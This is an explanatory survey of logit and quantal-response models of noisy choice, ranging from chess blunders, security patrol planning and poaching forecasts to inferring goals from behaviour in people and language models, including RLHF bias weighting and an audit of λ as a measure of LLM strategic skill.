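Suppose a researcher calculates that staying in lane is worth 1 more to drivers than changing lanes, and a driver changes lanes 20% of the time. The fitted λ is log 4, or about 1.39. These data could come from a driver who sometimes misjudges the traffic, or from one who never makes a mistake but needs the next exit 20% of the time, if reaching it is worth 2. A warning system would help the first driver but only annoy the second. More data of the same kind would not tell them apart, but a change in payoffs could. If staying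 in lane became worth 3 more than changing lanes, the driver who needs the exit would stop changing lanes, while the driver who misjudges traffic would still change about 1.5% of the time.

Omitting a motive can also make the estimate of λ too high. If the faster lane is usually more comfortable and the researcher counts only speed, drivers will seem to respond to speed more strongly than they do.

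### Chess moves and ratings

Chess avoids much of this problem because the players' main aim is clear and computers can evaluate every move. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the chess program Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 moves in each position from more than 6,000 tournament games. They then examined how move quality varied with players' Elo ratings, which depend only on game results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

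The program measures positions in pawns. Players lost more value per move when one side was well ahead, so Regan and Haworth compressed the scale, replacing an advantage of v pawns with log(1 + v) and treating disadvantages the same way. On this scale, losing half a pawn from an even position counts as a loss of 0.41, but dropping from a lead of 3 pawns to 2.5 counts as only 0.13.

If move i is worse than the best move by δᵢ on the compressed scale, the model first gives it a score of

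yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

and then a probability of

P(i) = P(best)^(1/yᵢ)

where P(best) takes the value that makes all the probabilities sum to one. A player with a low s, or sensitivity, notices smaller differences, so 1/s plays the role of λ. The second parameter, c, which Regan and Haworth call consistency, affects how quickly worse moves become unlikely. If c were 1 and probabilities were simply proportional to the scores, this would be the logit rule with λ = 1/s.

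The table shows some of the results for games from 2006 to 2009.

| Elo rating | s | c | How often players chose the program's top move | Average loss per move (compressed scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The parameters follow the ratings closely, though not perfectly. For example, s is slightly higher at 1900 than at 1700. A 2700 player would almost never lose to a 1600 player, yet their values of 1/s differ by a factor of only about two.

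Much of the difference in strength may come from large mistakes. In an even position with three moves, suppose the second is a tenth of a pawn worse than the best and the third is a whole pawn worse. With the values in the table, the model predicts that a 2700 player chooses them 68%, 32% and 0.05% of the time, and a 1600 player 61%, 34% and 4.4%. The logit rule cannot match either player's probabilities with one λ. If we fit λ to the two better moves, the rule makes the pawn-losing move about five times as likely as this model does for the stronger player, and about a fifth as likely for the weaker one.

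Regan and Haworth also fitted the model to games from the late 1970s and early 1990s. Players with the same rating had nearly the same s in each period, which suggests that Elo ratings had not inflated.

The fitted values are less secure as measures of error. Regan and Haworth estimated Rybka's rating at about 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used, so when a 2700-rated player chose a different move, the program may have been wrong. A player may also choose a slightly worse move because they know that a particular opponent dislikes the resulting positions, and that knowledge is private information even in chess. The model also treats successive moves as independent, although players follow plans.

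The fitting method is another reason for caution. When Regan and Haworth fitted the model by maximum likelihood, its predictions of average loss and of how often players would choose the top move were far off. They instead chose s and c so that the played moves fell in each percentile range of the model's predictions as often as they should. The resulting model predicts average behaviour well, but the failure of maximum likelihood suggests that its formula is wrong about some individual choices.

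### Difficulty and time in solved endgames

Computers have solved chess positions with up to six pieces, so researchers know whether each move leads to a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses these solutions to study 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online server and 880,000 by top tournament players. The paper counts a move as a blunder if the move worsens the result the player could force.

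The share of available moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, was a strong guide to how often people blundered. A simple formula roughly matched the relationship. If each sound move is k times as likely as each blunder, and the blunder potential is β, then

blunder rate = β / [k − (k − 1)β]

The best fit was k ≈ 15 for the amateurs and k ≈ 100 for the tournament players. When half the available moves are blunders, the formula gives blunder rates of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the tournament players. When 90% are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

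If all blunders lost the same amount, this would be the logit rule with k = exp(λ × loss), and the tournament players' λ would be about 1.7 times the amateurs'. Anderson and colleagues note that the match with standard quantal response is not exact, because they treat throwing away a win for a draw the same as throwing it away for a loss. Most of the amateur games were very fast, so time pressure probably accounts for some of the difference between the groups. Under this formula, the amateurs' blunder rate rises from 6% to 38% with no change in λ, because there are more bad moves to choose from. A count of someone's mistakes is therefore a poor measure of precision unless we also know what options they had.

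Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual blunders in a sample where half the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions from blunder potential alone were right 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left. A full set of difficulty measures gave 75% accuracy, and adding ratings and time did not improve it. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Skill mattered more when the researchers compared people facing exactly the same position, where the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy.

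In some common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. This is a problem for any model that treats skill simply as a higher λ, because in the logit rule a higher λ never lowers the expected payoff. The players had a forced win in these positions and nothing to gain by giving it up, so the blunders do not look deliberate. Perhaps stronger players share a rule of thumb that fails there, which would be a systematic error rather than noise.

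In three-minute games, the blunder rate rose sharply once players had less than about ten seconds left, but above that it barely changed with the time remaining. Players also blundered more often on moves they spent longer on, even in the same position. People probably think longest when they don't know what to do, as the drift-diffusion model would predict, so this pattern doesn't show that thinking causes blunders.

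### Planning patrols against a noisy attacker

Security planners have used noisy-rationality models to decide how to spread guards across more targets than they can protect. The defender first chooses the probability of guarding each target. The attacker observes these probabilities and picks one target. If target i has a guard with probability xᵢ, and the attacker gains Rᵢ when it is unguarded and Pᵢ (a negative number) when caught, the attacker's expected payoff is

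uᵢ = xᵢPᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ

When the attacker follows the logit rule, the defender calculates the probability of an attack on each target, multiplies it by the defender's expected payoff from that attack, and adds the results. The best plan is the set of guarding probabilities with the highest total. The model includes noise only in the attacker's choice because the defender moves first and uses a computer.

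Suppose a single guard can protect only one of two targets at a time. The attacker gains 4 from target A or 1 from target B if it is unguarded, and loses 1 if caught at either. The defender loses 2 from a successful attack on A and 8 from one on B. A planner who assumes a perfect optimiser guards A 71% of the time, the most possible before B becomes the better target. If the attacker then chooses A, the defender loses only 0.57 on average. But the two targets are now equally attractive, so a logit attacker picks B half the time and the defender's average loss is 3.14. If λ is 0.76, the best plan guards A only 34% of the time and reduces the average loss to 1.49. Against a perfect optimiser, this plan would lose 1.32 on average, compared with 0.57 under the first plan.

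In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues extended their 2011 work on this method with a game that resembled security at Los Angeles airport. Players on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw eight gates and, for each, the reward, the penalty and the chance that one of three guards was behind it. Each point was worth one cent. Maximum likelihood estimation gave a λ of 0.55 for 80 players in 35 games, and 0.76 for data from an earlier experiment.

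The researchers then used both values of λ to plan against new players. In six of seven payoff structures, both logit plans did significantly better than a plan that assumed a perfect optimiser, and they performed about equally well, so the planner did not need an exact λ. The logit model's advantage was in predicting how choices would spread across the gates other than the most popular one. It was no better at predicting the most popular gate, because both models always rank the same gate first.

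### Replacing expected payoff with a weighted sum

Players may not multiply rewards by probabilities at all. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the attacker's expected payoff with

w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ

and fixed λ at 1. They estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from 33 players in ten games. Under these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.37 at every target. Under the ordinary logit rule with λ = 0.76, the factor depends on the stakes. It is 0.43 for a target with a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, but 0.86 for one with a reward of 1 and a penalty of −1.

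Nguyen and colleagues tested both versions on 100 other payoff structures. The weighted-sum version predicted a distribution of choices statistically compatible with the data in 51% of them, compared with 8% for the expected-payoff version. Much of the apparent noise around expected payoff was therefore a predictable response to the guards.

The change also made planning more effective. A rival method called MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker deviates from the best target, without modelling the attacker. It had outperformed the ordinary logit planner, even after researchers re-estimated λ with plenty of data. Against Mechanical Turk players, the logit planner with the weighted sum did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 payoff structures and significantly worse in one. The weighted sum was useful even without a logit model of the attacker, since a version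 of MATCH that used it beat the original in 11 structures and lost in three.

Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Under the ordinary logit rule, λ was 0.91 for these experts and 0.77 for the Mechanical Turk players. With the weighted sum, the experts' weights were −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35, which were 12%, 46% and 133% larger in magnitude than the players' weights. A difference in precision alone would have scaled all three weights by the same factor. The uneven increases suggest that the experts also cared relatively more about rewards and penalties, although small samples may account for some of the difference.

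### From recruited players to poachers

All these players knew the exact odds and payoffs, and they risked a few cents. Poachers know neither the rangers' schedule nor the payoffs exactly, and researchers do not know what the poachers know. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues studied records from 2003 to 2015 for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, dividing the park into 2,522 cells of one square kilometre.

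Researchers had adapted the weighted-sum model to this park in a system called CAPTURE, which replaces the single λ with a list of weights on features such as animal density, distance to water and patrol effort. Rangers miss many well-hidden snares, so CAPTURE also estimates the chance that they will find signs of an attack. This chance is hard to separate from the chance of the attack itself. If rangers find snares in 5% of the cells they visit, poachers may have attacked 10% of those cells and rangers found half the attacks, or poachers may have attacked half the cells and rangers found a tenth of the attacks. CAPTURE sometimes predicted near-certain attacks in as many as 80% of cells.

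A combination of decision trees, which split the cells by simple rules about their features, scored 3.5 times as high as CAPTURE on Kar and colleagues' measure of predictive performance. In a one-month field test, rangers who followed its forecasts found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares, and recorded ten times as many signs of illegal activity as the historical average. The results are encouraging for the forecasts, although a comparison with past averages is weaker than one with patrols chosen at random over the same month. The decision trees do not use the logit rule, so the results are not evidence for it.

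In *Generative AI Against Poaching*, Kong, Wang and colleagues train their neural model on at most three years of data because ranger numbers, land use and the prices of wildlife products change over time. If the price of ivory doubled, poachers' stronger response to elephant density could look like greater precision in a model with fixed payoffs. The neural model predicted detected poaching better than earlier methods in two Ugandan parks, but the researchers had not yet run their planned field pilots.

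### Cutting in on the motorway

Driving data are much more complete than poaching records, because a drone can film every vehicle, but the payoffs are still unknown. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) used drone recordings of German motorways to predict when a driver would move into a tight gap in front of another car. The gaps were 1 to 4.5 seconds long, and a lane change counted as a cut-in if the driver completed it within three seconds of the end of the situation. About 21.5% of the 880,000 samples were cut-ins.

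In Song's model, one driver chooses whether to cut in or stay, and the other chooses whether to yield. The payoffs are weighted sums of features such as safety, comfort and efficiency. Song presents this as a quantal response equilibrium, but assumes that the payoff from cutting in does not depend on whether the other driver yields. The other driver's choice then has no effect on the prediction, which reduces to the logit rule for one person. The results therefore do not test whether drivers anticipate each other.

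Song does not estimate λ separately. The fitting procedure combines λ with the feature weights, and Song limits each weight to between −2 and 2. Several weights reached the upper limit, so the limit partly determined how precise the drivers appeared to be. Song also gave rare cut-ins extra importance during fitting, which pushed their predicted probabilities above the actual frequencies. This helps a car detect danger, but it means the weights do not measure how reliably drivers choose.

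The most accurate version was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% for always predicting "stay". When it predicted a cut-in, it was right 51% of the time, more than twice the base rate of 21.5%, but it caught only 24% of cut-ins. Another version caught 49%, and 42% of its cut-in predictions were correct. Song also reports much better results than an earlier physics-based model, but that model's figures cannot be right for these data, because at this base rate they imply more predicted cut-ins than there were samples.

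Song attributes much of the remaining error to things the drone cannot record, including distraction, fatigue, mood and risk tolerance. The model treats both distraction and risk tolerance as noise, even though a distracted driver may be making a mistake while a driver who tolerates more risk may be choosing exactly what they want.

### How much the payoffs reveal about λ

The logit rule's predictions depend on λ and the payoffs only through their product, so researchers who must estimate both can learn from choices only how people trade one feature against another. In Nguyen and colleagues' weights for Mechanical Turk players, one extra point of reward offsets a rise of about 3.8 percentage points in the chance of a guard, whatever λ is. Driving and poaching data can support such estimates if the model includes the features that matter, but they cannot show how precisely drivers or poachers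 pursue their goals.

The recruited players' λ has a definite unit because the experimenters set the payoffs in cents. But λ still depends on the assumption that players care about expected payoff, and the success of the weighted sum casts doubt on that assumption. Solved endgames are the best evidence from outside the laboratory that people make real mistakes and that better players usually make fewer. Even in these endgames, the size of a mistake depends on how much a player values a draw compared with a win.

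To estimate λ for drivers, a researcher would need at least one payoff of known size. A toll lane with a changing price could provide one, since the researcher could estimate λ per euro from how drivers respond to the price. The researcher would still be treating drivers' unobserved reasons for hurrying as noise.

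## Inferring goals from imperfect choices, in people and language models

Most research on noisy choice predicts what people will do from known payoffs. The inverse problem is to infer what people want from what they do. When the choices form a sequence, computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and they use it because it is often easier to show a machine how people behave than to write down everything people care about.

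Suppose someone chooses between two cafés on ten mornings and picks the first nine times. An observer considers three possibilities: the person values the first café 2 units more than the second, values the second 2 units more than the first, or is indifferent. If the observer assumes the person is a perfect optimiser, the one visit to the second café rules out a preference for the first, and the nine visits to the first rule out a preference for the second, so the observer has to conclude that the person is indifferent.

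Under the logit rule with λ = 1, someone who values the first café 2 units more than the second picks it 88% of the time. The observed sequence then has a probability of 0.038, compared with 0.00098 if the person is indifferent. For an observer who initially considered all three possibilities equally likely, a preference for the first café is now 39 times as likely as indifference, and nearly 9 million times as likely as an equally strong preference for the second.

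Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that researchers at first looked for payoffs under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers have since switched to a 2008 method based on the logit rule.

### What the choices reveal

As with the driving data, someone's choices let an observer estimate only the product of λ and the payoffs. If the person picks the better of two actions 80% of the time, λ times the payoff gap is log 4, or about 1.39. The gap could be 1.39 with λ = 1 or 0.139 with λ = 10, and observing more choices wouldn't show which.

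A third action lets an observer who sees only choice frequencies infer the ratio between payoff gaps, but not their size. In the earlier example with the coin flip, the sure payment and walking away, the choice probabilities at λ = 1 were 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The log odds are 1 between the coin flip and the sure payment, and 2 between the sure payment and walking away, so the second payoff gap is twice the first.

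One solution is to normalise the payoffs, such as by rescaling them to a range of 1, which makes estimates from different games comparable. With the worst payoff set to 0, the payoffs are then 1, 2/3 and 0, and λ is 3. But a person who cares a lot and chooses carelessly gets the same numbers as one who cares little and chooses carefully.

An observer learns from a chooser's mistakes how large the payoffs are relative to one another. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for people who are still finding out what they like. A no-regret learner may start badly, but its average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. An observer who assumes that the learner's latest action is the best one can do almost as well as the learner. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much worse the other actions are, because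 the learner may hardly ever take them.

A logit learner keeps making mistakes even after its payoff estimates are accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer who knows λ and the sum of the payoffs can recover each payoff increasingly well from how often the learner takes each action.

### Recovering payoffs and precision together

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates payoffs and λ together for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes the players are in a logit QRE with a common λ and that each payoff is a weighted sum of features the researcher can observe.

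A small game shows how the method works. Suppose Row wins an unknown amount a from Column at (Up, Left) and an unknown amount b at (Down, Right), and neither wins anything otherwise. The researcher sees Row play Up 48.9% of the time and Column play Left 19.1%. For Row, Up is worth 0.191a and Down is worth 0.809b. For Column, Left is worth −0.489a and Right is worth −0.511b. Setting λ times each payoff difference equal to the log odds gives

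λ(0.191a − 0.809b) = −0.044

λ(0.511b − 0.489a) = −1.44

Solving these two linear equations gives λa ≈ 4 and λb ≈ 1, so Row's prize at (Up, Left) is four times the other one. To find λ, Virk and colleagues assume the researcher knows the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the length is 1, λ is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.12, and the prizes are 0.97 and 0.24.

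Larger games usually give more equations than unknowns, so the method finds the best fit by least squares. Virk and colleagues prove that, when the length is known, the answer is unique exactly when two conditions hold. There must be at least as many independent equations as weights, so this small game could not determine four weights. Play must also not be completely even, because λ = 0 produces even play whatever the payoffs are.

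The errors in the weights and in 1/λ shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed plays. The method needs more data if any action is rare, because the log odds of a rare action are hard to estimate.

If the true length is 5 and the researcher assumes 1, the estimated λ is five times too high, but the ratio of the prizes is still 4 to 1. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 20 actions per player and 8 features. The error in the relative weights stayed low even when the assumed length was a tenth of the true length or ten times it. The assumption of equilibrium is a more serious concern, because players in experiments often have wrong beliefs about each other, and the estimated payoffs would partly reflect those beliefs.

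### A goal and its opposite

The logit rule gives the same probabilities if we reverse the signs of both λ and every payoff, because λu = (−λ)(−u). The frequencies of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 could therefore come from someone with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 and λ = 1, or from someone with payoffs of −3, −2 and 0 and λ = −1, who tends to pick whatever is worst for them. Researchers exclude the second person by assuming, without evidence from the choices themselves, that λ is not negative.

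Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem is much more general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Someone who eats cake every morning might want cake and plan well, want to avoid cake and always act against their own goals, or want nothing and act from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

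Not knowing the sign of the payoff matters far more than not knowing its unit, because a helper who gets the sign wrong will choose the action the person likes least. Getting the unit wrong doesn't change which action the helper thinks the person likes best. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if the helper cannot rule out any reward function, then for every plan the helper could follow, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

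When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, and some absurd explanations need hardly any more than that. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes, so it is probably longer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols to any explanation, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a goal to its opposite.

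The argument about simplicity is less secure than the one-line proof. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one, which nobody has defined satisfactorily. The shortest program that reproduces human behaviour may also be one that simulates people's real goals and their flawed planning. The absurd explanations would then be no shorter, because they also contain a description of the behaviour. This reply is weaker against the explanation in which people have the opposite goals, which is still only a few symbols longer.

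Another objection is that the same trick works in physics, where we could reverse two signs in a theory without changing its predictions, and nobody worries about that. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that physicists can use either of two versions of general relativity with no practical difference if both agree on all possible data. The choice between possible goals does matter, because someone who wants to help has to act on one of them.

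Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give the most useful reply, which is that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Researchers can build such assumptions into a model, although they can't derive them from behaviour alone. For example, the logit rule with a positive λ assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more they want it, and that their mistakes follow a particular pattern. These assumptions leave only the unit of payoff undetermined.

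### Assuming too much precision

The observer of the café visits reached a sensible conclusion by assuming λ = 1. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of λ, using the same nine visits to the first café and one to the second.

| Assumed λ | Odds between "values the first café by 2 more" and "indifferent" |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 to 1 for the preference |
| 1 | 39 to 1 for the preference |
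| 3 | 2.5 to 1 for the preference |
| 5 | 22 to 1 for indifference |
| 10 | about 470,000 to 1 for indifference |

If the assumed λ is too low, the observer still favours the right answer but is less sure of it. If the assumed λ is too high, the observer becomes nearly certain of a wrong answer because of one visit.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal and colleagues used simulations and a user study to test how the assumed λ affects inference. Researchers had usually set λ to the same fixed value for every kind of human feedback. Overestimating λ could make both the inferred payoffs and the decisions based on them much worse. Estimating a separate λ from data for each kind of feedback worked better, even when people's errors were systematic. When people's behavior was far from optimal, their choices between two options revealed more about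 the payoffs than their demonstrations of a task did, even at the same λ.

In the café example, the size of the preference was fixed. An observer who can adjust the payoffs freely could offset a λ that is ten times too high by making every payoff ten times too small. The options would still be ranked correctly, but the error would matter when someone compared the payoffs with a known price. If a driver takes a quiet road 80% of the time, the road is worth €1.39 more to the driver than the alternative at λ = 1 per euro, but only €0.28 more at λ = 5. If the quiet road had a €1 toll, a navigation app would recommend it using the first estimate but not the second.

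Systematic errors are harder to correct. Suppose someone wants to save money but gives in to nine out of ten temptations to spend it. At any positive λ, the logit rule implies that they prefer spending, so a lower λ makes the observer less confident in that conclusion but can't reverse it. Independent errors tend to average out over many choices, but these don't, and a hundred more observations would only make the observer more certain of the wrong conclusion.

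### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

Systematic errors also affect the training of language models. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns scores that make people's choices probable under the two-action logit rule. Training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

This method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually assumes the same λ for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) vary λ in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. One of their examples is a well-known problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than simply a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

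Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability D that someone's choice reflects a bias of this kind. They then set

λ = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(θ − D))]

where θ is the value of D at which λ falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a λ of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.018.

Suppose three people prefer a biased answer and one prefers the correct answer. With λ = 1 for everyone, the reward model fits best when it scores the biased answer log 3, or 1.10, higher than the correct one. If D is 0.9 for the three biased choices and 0.1 for the other, the best fit scores the correct answer about 3.6 higher. D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids the mistake about Linda still gets a high λ.

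The experiments used two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, one of 205 questions and the other of 30,000 test cases. Horter and colleagues paired an unbiased answer with a biased one, and normally marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Language models trained with the varying λ chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

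These results are promising, but Horter and colleagues simulated the biased preferences instead of collecting them from people. The method also depends on the judge identifying which answers are mistakes. For the larger set, they used 20 labelled examples per bias to find which biases the judge systematically got backwards, and reversed its verdicts on those. The labels are the kind of outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann argue is necessary, since the comparisons alone could not show that three out of four people were wrong.

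### Language models in social dilemmas

Researchers also use the inverse problem to study what language models pursue in their own decisions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play games with one partner over one to five rounds. The prompt described the fixed rule that the partner followed.

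In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the pair. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they kept unless they contribute enough together. In the resource game, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. All three games also have an environmental outcome that doesn't affect the players' earnings.

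Abels and colleagues describe a model's goals by the weights it gives to money, equality and the environment, and by how it divides the weight on money between itself and its partner. The sizes of the three weights must sum to one, which separates them from λ. The rest of their model describes how decisions can go wrong:

- λ determines how closely choices follow the calculated value of each action.
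- A discount factor reduces the value of later rounds.
- A planning parameter gives the probability of looking only one round ahead.
- A repetition parameter makes the previous action more or less likely.
- A lapse rate gives the probability of choosing an action at random, like a tremble.

They estimate these together with the goals because the same behaviour can have several causes. If a model contributes nothing to a partner who copies its last move, it may not value the partner's payoff, or it may not have considered the partner's next move. Games of different lengths help distinguish these explanations, because there is nothing left to plan for in the last round. Abels and colleagues also repeated 100 of the 500 versions of each game ten times, which showed how much a model's choices varied when nothing else changed.

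The full model predicted choices in new versions of the games better than a model that estimated goals but assumed almost perfect decisions. It also did better than a model that estimated errors but assumed the language models had exactly the goals in their instructions. So both goals and errors helped to explain the behaviour.

Without instructions about what to value, all three language models gave about equal weight to their own money and the other person's in standard preference tests. In games, they gave almost all the weight to their own money.

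Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 sets of priorities. The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but their values depended on the game. When told to care only about the environment, the models had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the resource game. In the resource game, taking less from the stock can raise a player's own earnings as well as protect the resource, so choices may not separate the two goals well.

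Estimates from one game, applied to another without adjustment, usually predicted a model's choices at least as accurately as assuming that it followed its instructions perfectly. This is good evidence that the estimates describe more than a single game. It does not show that the division between goals and errors is correct, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that other divisions might fit equally well. They also used only one wording for each game and each set of instructions.

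Even with the normalisation, λ is hard to compare across goals, because a model that puts a third as much weight on its own earnings as another needs three times the λ to respond to them as strongly.

### An audit of λ as a measure of strategic skill

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* shows how easily a ranking of language models can go wrong when it treats λ as a measure of strategic skill. The paper's first version, from March 2026, presented λ as a measure of strategic sophistication. The corrected version withdraws much of this, following a check of the original transcripts of 1,855 games between seven models.

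In the main game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, but a player loses points if the opponent challenges a bluff. The next table covers the five models with enough usable answers. The bluff rates are for secret numbers of 3 or lower. The last two columns give the typical probability that each prediction method assigned to decisions it had not seen. Guessing would give 0.50.

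| Model | Bluff rate | Fitted λ | Prediction from a fixed bluff rate | Prediction from QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 29% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku | 73% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The 95% confidence intervals for λ are 0.93 to 1.31 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 to 0.58 for Claude Haiku, which appears to separate the models clearly. But the formula used to estimate λ assigned a successful bluff a payoff of the claimed number plus 2, while the game never awarded the claimed number. QRE also predicted whether a model would bluff hardly better than a coin flip. Assuming that each model bluffs at a constant rate, regardless of payoffs, gave better predictions.

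The fitted values of λ from a repeated prisoner's dilemma are even more misleading. Six models had a fitted λ of zero, which suggests random play, yet they cooperated in about 90% or more of their usable answers. The payoff formula usually favoured defection, so λ = 0 fitted better than any positive value.

The first version had also reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in this game and interpreted its defections as strategic. But the model had often used up its limit of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, before answering. The software recorded these empty replies as defections, and they made up 78% of the model's moves.

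Describing the bluffing game in more formal language or listing only the rules raised GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. A λ fitted under one description could therefore be wrong for another, even with the same payoffs.

### Sampling temperature and λ

A language model scores every possible next token, and the software then draws one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the sampling temperature. This is the logit rule with precision 1/T, applied to the model's scores instead of payoffs.

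Suppose the model answers with a single token, and the score of each answer is k times its payoff plus a constant. The probability of an answer is then proportional to exp(k × payoff/T), so

λ = k/T

The model's training and the prompt determine k, and the user chooses T. At k = 1, a temperature of 1 gives λ = 1 and a temperature of 0.5 gives λ = 2, although the model scores its options the same way in both cases. As T approaches zero, λ goes to infinity, even if the model scores the best answer only slightly above the others.

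A language model's fitted λ therefore measures how closely its sampled answers follow the researcher's payoff formula at a particular temperature, not how well the model understands the game. The audit used a temperature of 1, while Abels and colleagues used 0.6 and treated temperature as separate from the precision they estimated. Under the simple formula, this difference alone would make λ about 1.7 times as high at 0.6 as at 1.

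The formula may not hold when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Randomness then enters at each step of the reasoning, and the final answer may be almost determined by what the model has already written. In the audit, Claude Haiku's bluff rates were 57%, 65%, 50% and 55% at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, with no clear trend. Ten games at each temperature were too few to show whether temperature affects λ. For models that answer directly, researchers could separate k from T by reading the scores before sampling.
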